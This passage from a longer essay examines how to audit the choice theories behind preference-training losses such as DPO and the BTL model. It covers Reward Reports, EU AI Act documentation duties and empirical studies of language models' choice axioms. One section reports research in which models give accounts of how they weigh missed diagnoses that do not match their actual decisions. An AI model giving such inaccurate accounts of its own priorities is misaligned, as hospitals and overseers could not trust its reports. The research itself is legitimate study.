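The auditor could not have worked out the company's theory from its loss. *DPO Unchained* proves that the same training formula can accompany any increasing link. Even the logistic link has several derivations, which have different consequences but can lead to an identical loss. A company that assumes independent Gumbel noise on every answer is committed to IIA on menus, while one that assumes only the product rule for pairs is not. One company may also treat the noise as error and another as taste.

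A developer should declare which theory of choice it assumes before the test results are in. Otherwise, if it has enough theories to fall back on, it never has to admit that an assumption failed. After the check on the three answers, for example, the company could say that it had only ever assumed random utility. The results are compatible with that, because a population made up of two BTL groups is still a random utility model.

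A developer who sets the choice model aside, as Zhou and colleagues do, makes no claim about labelers. An auditor can therefore check the algebra but has no theory of choice to test.

The auditor should also compare the derived formula with the one the developer runs. Zhou and colleagues list IPO's squared loss among the variants their framework covers, but in the version they derive, the loss stays at zero once the reward gap passes its target. IPO's own loss rises again past that point. Zhou and colleagues say elsewhere that their main theorem rules out formulas that do this, so a developer who trained with IPO could not cite that theorem to justify the loss.

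### Derivations before and after the design

DPO's derivation produced its loss, whereas Zhou and colleagues derived SimPO's margin after developers had already adopted it.

The mathematics is equally valid whether the theory came before the loss or after it, but the order affects what the derivation is evidence of. Someone who looks for a theory to fit an existing formula will usually find one, so the fit is weak evidence about how labelers choose. A theory that guided the design at least explains why the developer made particular choices, and the developer may have tested it along the way.

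An auditor can look for evidence of whether the theory or the loss came first. Dated design notes help, as do records of alternatives that the company rejected because of the theory. Annotation instructions can help too. If they force labelers to choose, they fit the BTL model, which doesn't allow abstention. If the company later claimed to have worked from a theory that allows abstention, those instructions would be evidence against that claim.

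### Reward Reports

Reinforcement learning has a precedent for this kind of documentation. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that developers document what a system optimises before they deploy it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a six-section template covering the system's basic details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

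They argue that model cards, the short documents that often accompany a released model, do not record why designers chose a learning algorithm, what they expect of it, and "what evidence would challenge those assumptions". In their template, designers report how they engineered the reward, under what conditions its measurements are valid, which other algorithms they tried, and which engineering tricks had a surprisingly large effect. The imagined company could put most of the audit table under these headings. The template does not explicitly require a theory of choice, so a developer could complete it without explaining the link between theory and loss.

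Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference from other documentation. Designers use it to record what they changed and why, and they also name events that would trigger a new review. For the company, one trigger might be a calibration error of more than 3 points in any group of labelers. A changelog written as the changes were made would also show whether a derivation came before the loss.

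The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues worked with its designers to turn the published material into a Reward Report. The exercise raised questions about how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would lead Meta to take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. None of the tests in the audit table would answer these questions, because the questions concern control over the system rather than the accuracy of its reward.

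Three of the same researchers, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, traced the origins of RLHF's assumptions in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023). Reinforcement learning developed around problems in which designers could treat rewards and penalties as fixed. RLHF applies the same kind of optimisation to human preferences, which change as people gain experience. The researchers argue that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which seems to justify this step, does not account for how biology, psychology and culture keep changing what people value.

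The noise in the BTL model does not solve this problem, because the model assumes fixed utilities. If the share of people who choose A falls from 80 to 60 per cent over a year, a dataset that pools the year evenly gives 70 per cent, which was the true share only briefly. This is why the table includes a test for stable utilities, and why an audit can go out of date.

### European documentation duties

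The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, have had to keep technical documentation containing the information listed in Annex XI of the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign to help demonstrate compliance, gathers the required information into a single form.

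Several questions on the *Model Documentation Form* bear on preference losses:

- A description of the training process, including key design choices, the assumptions made, what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of different parameters (about 400 words).
- A rationale explaining how and why the developer made the key design choices (about 200 words).
- An account of how the developer obtained and selected data, including its methods for annotating them (about 300 words).

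The imagined company could fit its whole disclosure into these answers. It could name the loss, link, penalty and β, state that it assumes the BTL model for pairs but not for menus, and report that labelers had to choose. But a developer who followed the form's sample answer would give an auditor nothing to test. The sample names the loss only for the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word. For preference training, it mentions only a dataset of human preferences, ten passes through the data, and the aim of aligning the model with human values.

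Few people can read the answers. National authorities and the AI Office, which is the Commission body that supervises these models, may see them only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary, and the recipients must keep the answers confidential. Businesses that build products on the model receive other parts of the form, but not these three answers. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but does not require it. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* criticises this limitation. Qualifying open-source models are exempt from the duty unless they pose systemic risk.

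Signatories must update the documentation and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model goes on the market. An official could therefore compare the rationale a developer gave at release with the one it gives after a dispute, which could help to establish when the developer adopted a theory.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

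The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One concerned safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other, sent to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content, also covered copyright. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these accounts mentions preference losses or the assumptions behind them. The authorities have the power to ask about these, but there is no public sign that they have done so.

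### What developers publish

Developers with no duty to publish can choose what to disclose. Academic papers on preference training normally give the loss in full, but companies' reports on their own products have varied much more. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out details of the training method, while Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) named DPO and gave β as 0.1.

Meta's paper also described two changes that the DPO derivation does not cover, which it presented as ways to keep training stable. The researchers left some formatting tokens out of the loss and added a second term that pushes the policy to make the chosen answer more likely. An auditor could still test whether labelers follow the BTL model, but could no longer read the policy's log-ratios as the rewards in DPO's derivation.

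The selection of records can matter even more. Meta had labelers rate how much better the chosen answer was, and trained only on pairs with a clear difference. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A and 40 choose B, but only 30 of those who chose A and 5 of those who chose B find their choice clearly better. The full set of choices implies a utility difference of 0.41. After the filter, 35 records remain and 30 of them favour A, which implies a difference of 1.79. An auditor who knew about the loss, the link and β but not the filter would conclude that the model was badly overconfident, and might blame the choice theory for an effect of the filter.

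## What the derivation shows about the trained model

Suppose the company with the health assistant passes every test in the audit. It then tells a hospital that the assistant's behaviour is justified, because its training loss follows from a theory of human choice. To reach that conclusion, the company needs five further claims:

1. Training reaches the minimum of the loss.
2. The trained model's own choices satisfy the theory's axioms.
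3. A loss with a better foundation leads to better decisions.
4. The utilities that training recovers from choices measure how well off people are.
5. People's preferences give the assistant a reason to act on them.

The first claim would be enough to show that the assistant tends to give answers that labelers choose. "Justified" implies more than that, and the other claims are needed to show it.

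### Reaching the minimum

The proofs about DPO and reward models concern the expected loss, an average over unlimited records. Training lowers the average loss over the records that the developer has, and the minimum of that loss can be far from the minimum of the expected loss. With one judgement per pair, DPO can widen every gap without limit, as it does for unanimous choices. Developers prevent this by stopping early or restricting the policy. They therefore deliberately release a model that does not minimise the loss on its dataset, and the derivation includes no rule for when to stop training.

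More judgements make the estimate of the utility difference more precise, but slowly. If 80 of 100 people pick A, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent, which corresponds to a utility difference between 0.94 and 1.99. Halving that range takes about four times as many people. The policy's probabilities for answers that nobody compared depend on how the network generalises, which no theory of choice describes.

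In a small enough problem, training gets close to the optimum. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, trained a small language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an object it should not touch. Each push had only 12 possible outcomes, so the researchers could calculate the optimum of the BTL loss before training, and the model ended up near it. The effect of a single update was much harder to predict, and their forecasts of it were barely better than a forecast of no change. Nobody can list all the possible answers to a health question, so the company cannot calculate an optimum to compare its assistant with.

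### Axioms for labelers and axioms for models

The axioms behind a loss describe labelers, but in one respect every language model satisfies them automatically. A model scores each possible next piece of text, and an exponential formula turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise. IIA therefore holds within a single prompt, whatever loss the developer used. The axioms only test the model when the same options appear in different prompts.

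Buchanan and Foster ran that test on twelve models. Each model chose between investments with stated expected returns and standard deviations, and had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. They corrected for any tendency to favor an option because of its position in all the tests except reflexivity and completeness. A score of 1 means the model satisfied the axiom perfectly.

| Axiom | What the model should do | Lowest score | Highest score |
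|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favour an investment with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse option gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Favour A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answer with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| IIA | Keep the odds between two options when a clearly worse third appears | 0.122 | 0.920 |
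| Reflexivity | Treat two copies of one investment alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |

If the third option had the same effect in every comparison, a score of 0.122 would mean it changed the odds fifteenfold, and a score of 0.920 would mean it changed them by 17 per cent. Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest axiom, although reflexivity scores were lower for eleven of the twelve models. They regard the reflexivity failures as harmless, since a model that always picks the first of two identical investments ends up with the same investment. The IIA failures mostly change how strongly a model favours an option, so they are likely to change its choice only when two options are nearly equal. The study did not compare training losses, so it cannot show whether preference training caused these failures.

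Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter test of transitivity, the stochastic transitivity condition from the audit table. It constrains how often a model makes each choice as well as which option it favours. Seven open-weight models compared every pair among 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, which joke was funnier, and which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma.

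In nearly every case, the violations were larger than chance could explain under a model with one score per item and a single increasing link from scores to choices. When the researchers held the wording and option order fixed, they found significant violations for every combination of model and task (p < 0.01). For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

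These results are compatible with the high transitivity scores for investments. Buchanan and Foster checked only the direction of each preference, and a model can get every direction right while violating the stricter condition. Investments that differ in two numbers are probably easier to rank consistently than jokes. A statistically significant violation may also be small.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves like a group of voters, each with a consistent ranking, and that any one answer comes from one of them. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking. On the sacrifice task, they found the equivalent of 4.9 rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B but only one in Gemma 4 31B, so a mixture does not explain Gemma's violations there. If the suggestion is right for other models, a patient who asks the assistant one question gets an answer from one of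 these rankings, even if the assistant's answers look stable on average.

The preferences of a BTL reward model can't form a cycle. But asking the trained model to compare two jokes gives it a new prompt, and its reply doesn't have to agree with the scores the jokes themselves would get.

Even perfect coherence would not show that a model's attitude to risk suits a particular client. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two risk attitudes that they had picked in advance, one almost neutral towards risk and the other more cautious, and report that its choices closely matched the targets. Both targets satisfy the axioms, but they rank some investments differently. Given a choice between a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10 and a 12 per cent return with a standard deviation of 45, the first target ranks the riskier investment higher and the second ranks the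 safer one higher.

A loss based on human choice also doesn't guarantee a model that chooses as people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in behavioural experiments. Instruction-tuned models predicted the responses slightly less well than the base models they came from, with an average effect size of 0.11. The gap grew from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.16 for Qwen3.5. The study covers all training after the base model, so preference losses may be only part of the cause. Still, preference training can make a model differ from people, because it favours the answer that people pick when they judge, which may not be the answer they would give themselves. For example, a labeler can recognise the right solution to a puzzle that they would have got wrong.

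### Models' reports of their own goals

Asking a model about its priorities is a poor substitute for studying its choices. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on simplified medical cases involving structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. For each case, they asked for the probability of the condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then fitted a logit choice model to find the relative costs of missed diagnoses, false alarms and deferrals that best explained the decisions. They also asked the LLMs to state these costs.

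Leaving deferral aside, a model that treats a missed diagnosis as nine times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose whenever the probability exceeds 10 per cent. If it reports a ratio of nine but diagnoses only above 25 per cent, its decisions imply a ratio of three. Yamin and colleagues found that all the models had trouble describing the weights behind their decisions and adopting weights given in a prompt. Their decisions were largely but not perfectly consistent. A hospital that asks the assistant how it weighs missed diagnoses may therefore get an answer that doesn't match the assistant's decisions.

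### Training on the decision-maker's priorities

The hospital could instead ask the company to build its priorities into the loss, but Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) show in *Misaligned by Design* that this can backfire. If missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the natural choice seems to be to make errors on pneumonia cases count 99 times as much in training.

The researchers trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays in two ways. One used a loss with the 99-to-1 weights. The other used the standard loss and applied the weights to the network's forecasts afterwards. The second method did better on the weighted loss at every stage of training and in all five runs, even though only the first method trains on that loss. The second method also did better in their other application, which used transformers to classify images from CIFAR, a standard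 dataset.

Autor and colleagues explain that a loss determines both which forecast is best given what the network has learned and how much the network gains by learning more. Weighting can improve the forecasts while reducing the gain from learning, the danger Gans identified in theory.

For example, a network might not yet be able to tell apart two equally large groups of patients, with pneumonia risks of 30 and 70 per cent. If the log loss weights pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily as other cases, the forecast that minimizes it is 97.7 per cent for the first group, 99.6 per cent for the second and 99.0 per cent for the two combined. Learning to separate the groups would reduce the ordinary log loss by 12 per cent but the weighted loss by only 6 per cent.

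A network that learned perfectly would do equally well with either method, so the problem comes from imperfect learning, which is normal. The results from Autor and colleagues give a developer a reason to compare weighted training with ordinary training followed by an adjustment. But they studied classifiers, so their results do not show that weighted preference losses such as KTO's fail in the same way.

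### When the most popular outcome is not the most likely

A loss that is right for one question can also be wrong for another that looks similar. Before Shi and colleagues trained their model on comparisons, its forecasts of hazards, such as the cube falling or touching the protected object, were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points on new layouts. For each comparison, the simulation produced an outcome, and a judge always picked whichever of two descriptions was closer to it. The researchers then fitted the BTL model to these choices, using their own model's probabilities as the strengths of the outcomes. This amounts to using the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy.

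After training, the model assigned 33 to 43 per cent of its probability to outcomes that never occurred in 80 simulations of the same push with varying friction, control delay and position error.

For example, suppose a cube stops on the left half the time, on the right half the time, and never in the middle. The judge compares "left" with "middle". If the cube stops on the left, "left" wins. If it stops on the right, "middle" wins because it is closer to where the cube stopped. Each description wins half the time, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The BTL model therefore gives all three outcomes the same strength, and the trained model assigns a probability of one third to the middle, where the cube never stops.

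The fitted model in this example correctly forecasts which description will win each comparison, but it is a mistake to read its strengths as forecasts of what the cube will do. More comparisons would not remove this error, because it is present at the optimum. When Shi and colleagues trained on the same comparisons with a loss that included the judge's rule, the model put at most 1.4 per cent of its probability on outcomes that never occurred.

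BTL training harmed the robot's decisions less than it harmed the probabilities. The robot carried out a push only if the forecast risk was below a threshold that suited the original model, and after BTL training it rejected more safe pushes. It earned 3.2 percentage points less utility per decision than it did with the model whose training loss included the judge's rule, and 1.3 to 1.8 points less on new pushes. Resetting the threshold recovered the lost utility, but required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace. When the researchers left out four physically impossible outcomes, about 29 points of probability were still misplaced, but the average loss of utility fell below one point.

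The experiment used one simulated task, one small model and one kind of judge. But an assistant that tells patients how long recovery takes could make the same mistake. If most patients recover either within a week or after three months, labelers who know how each case turned out might often choose "about six weeks" because it is never far off.

### Utility and welfare

A model can make good decisions according to the fitted utilities without making anyone better off. Economists have debated the link between utility and welfare when discussing Harsanyi's theorem, which its defenders use to justify adding up people's utilities. Amartya Sen objected to that use of the theorem in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

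A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents a person's choices between gambles, but it need not measure the person's welfare. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a good outcome for certain and a coin toss between a poor outcome and an excellent one. Her utilities for the poor, good and excellent outcomes can then be 0, 1 and 2. Her choices are consistent with welfare levels of 0, 1 and 2, but also with levels of 0, 1 and 4 if she is so cautious that she values an even chance of 4 units no more than 1 unit for certain.

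Suppose Ann and Ben have the same preferences, and that the poor, good and excellent outcomes give each of them welfare of 0, 1 and 4. One policy gives both of them the good outcome, and another gives Ann the excellent outcome and Ben the poor one. The utilities add up to 2 under both policies, but total welfare is 2 under the first and 4 under the second. Harsanyi's sum of utilities therefore measures total welfare only if welfare is a linear function of utility, which his theorem does not establish. Harsanyi replied that the risks people will take for an outcome show how much it matters to them. That is a reasonable hypothesis about welfare, but it needs its own argument.

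The objection is stronger for utilities that come from choice probabilities. Suppose labelers choose A over B by 4 to 1, B over C by 4 to 1, and A over C by 16 to 1. The BTL model can describe these choices with utilities of 2.77, 1.39 and 0, or with Luce's strengths of 16, 4 and 1.

| Policy | Average utility | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Always give B | 1.39 | 4 |
| Give A half the time and C half the time | 1.39 | 8.5 |

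The RLHF objective averages the utilities inferred from labelers' choices, but those choices do not show that the utilities are on the right scale to average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from choices between gambles, which show how people weigh a certain outcome against a chance of a better one, whereas labelers choose only between definite answers.

The size of a fitted gap is also a poor measure of how much the difference affects anyone's welfare, as in the earlier example of the reply with a spelling mistake.

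Labelers may not be judging welfare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people's preferences about their own welfare from their judgements of what is best all things considered, and notes that the preferences a developer collects may be neither. In its example, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers may be a good guide to what they would enjoy, but they leave out legal and moral considerations. The health company's labelers judge which answer would be more accurate and useful to somebody else, which is a different question again.

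### Do preferences give reasons?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call an approach "preferentist" if it treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values and aims to satisfy them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most left values undefined and used preferences as a stand-in. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, makes a similar point about systems in wide use.

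One objection from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that some values have no common scale. A person may have to choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not consider the two equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a small cash bonus to one should make it the better choice, but this person may still have no preference after the bonus is added.

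The BTL model cannot represent options that people can't compare. Suppose people split evenly between staying and moving, and 95 per cent choose moving with a bonus over moving without it. The model then predicts that 95 per cent will choose moving with the bonus over staying. If people can't compare the two ways of life, that split should remain close to even. A developer could test for this pattern, but the test would have to include the bonus, because an even split between staying and moving alone would look like a tie.

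A defender of a single scale can reply that rationality requires one, because a person without it can be led into a loss. Someone who can't rank staying against moving might trade moving with the bonus for staying, then trade staying for moving without the bonus. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, answer that the person can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. They add that for many utility functions, no practical computation can find the choices that expected utility theory requires. Proponents of rank-dependent utility also dispute the theory's independence axiom.

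Even if people ought to maximise expected utility, expected utility theory would not explain which preferences are acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from values and reasons, and a record of a choice leaves out the reasons. One labeler may choose an answer because it is honest and another because it is long. Their records would be identical, but they would want different things from the next answer.

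Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers should instead train a system to meet the standards of its social role, which everyone with a stake in it should negotiate. In their account, a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, respects the values behind a request and avoids harming others. Patients, clinicians and regulators might agree, for instance, that a health assistant must mention dangerous side effects even if most readers prefer a shorter answer.

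People may not agree on such standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people would hypothetically agree to, but someone must then decide what those norms are. Their proposal also doesn't remove the need for a theory of choice. To teach a model what a good assistant does, developers might ask people which of two answers better meets the standard and fit a loss to their judgements, but this would bring back the problems of noise, disagreement and near-copies.

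### Preferences as evidence

A developer can defend preference-based training without claiming that preferences are the foundation of value. A labeler's choice can be evidence that an answer is accurate, clear or kind, just as testimony can be evidence that an event happened. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise conclude that preferences can "serve as proxies for our values". They point out that labelers in RLHF usually judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, so existing methods already train models towards the norms of a role. They also accept a single reward scale for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily weigh time against comfort.

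Some preferences may also matter in themselves. If an answer affects only the person who asked for it, the fact that they would choose it after careful thought is a reason to give it to them. This argument gives much less support to the quick judgements labelers make on behalf of strangers.

If choices are evidence, a theory of choice acts as a model of measurement, used to estimate the quality of answers from noisy judgements. It therefore needs to describe how labelers actually choose, whether or not they choose as an ideally rational person would. A developer can also give some judgements less weight than others. The company in the audit can favour the nurses over people without medical training because the nurses know more about drugs, which makes their preferences better evidence about accuracy. It would need a moral reason to do so if preferences were the foundation of value.
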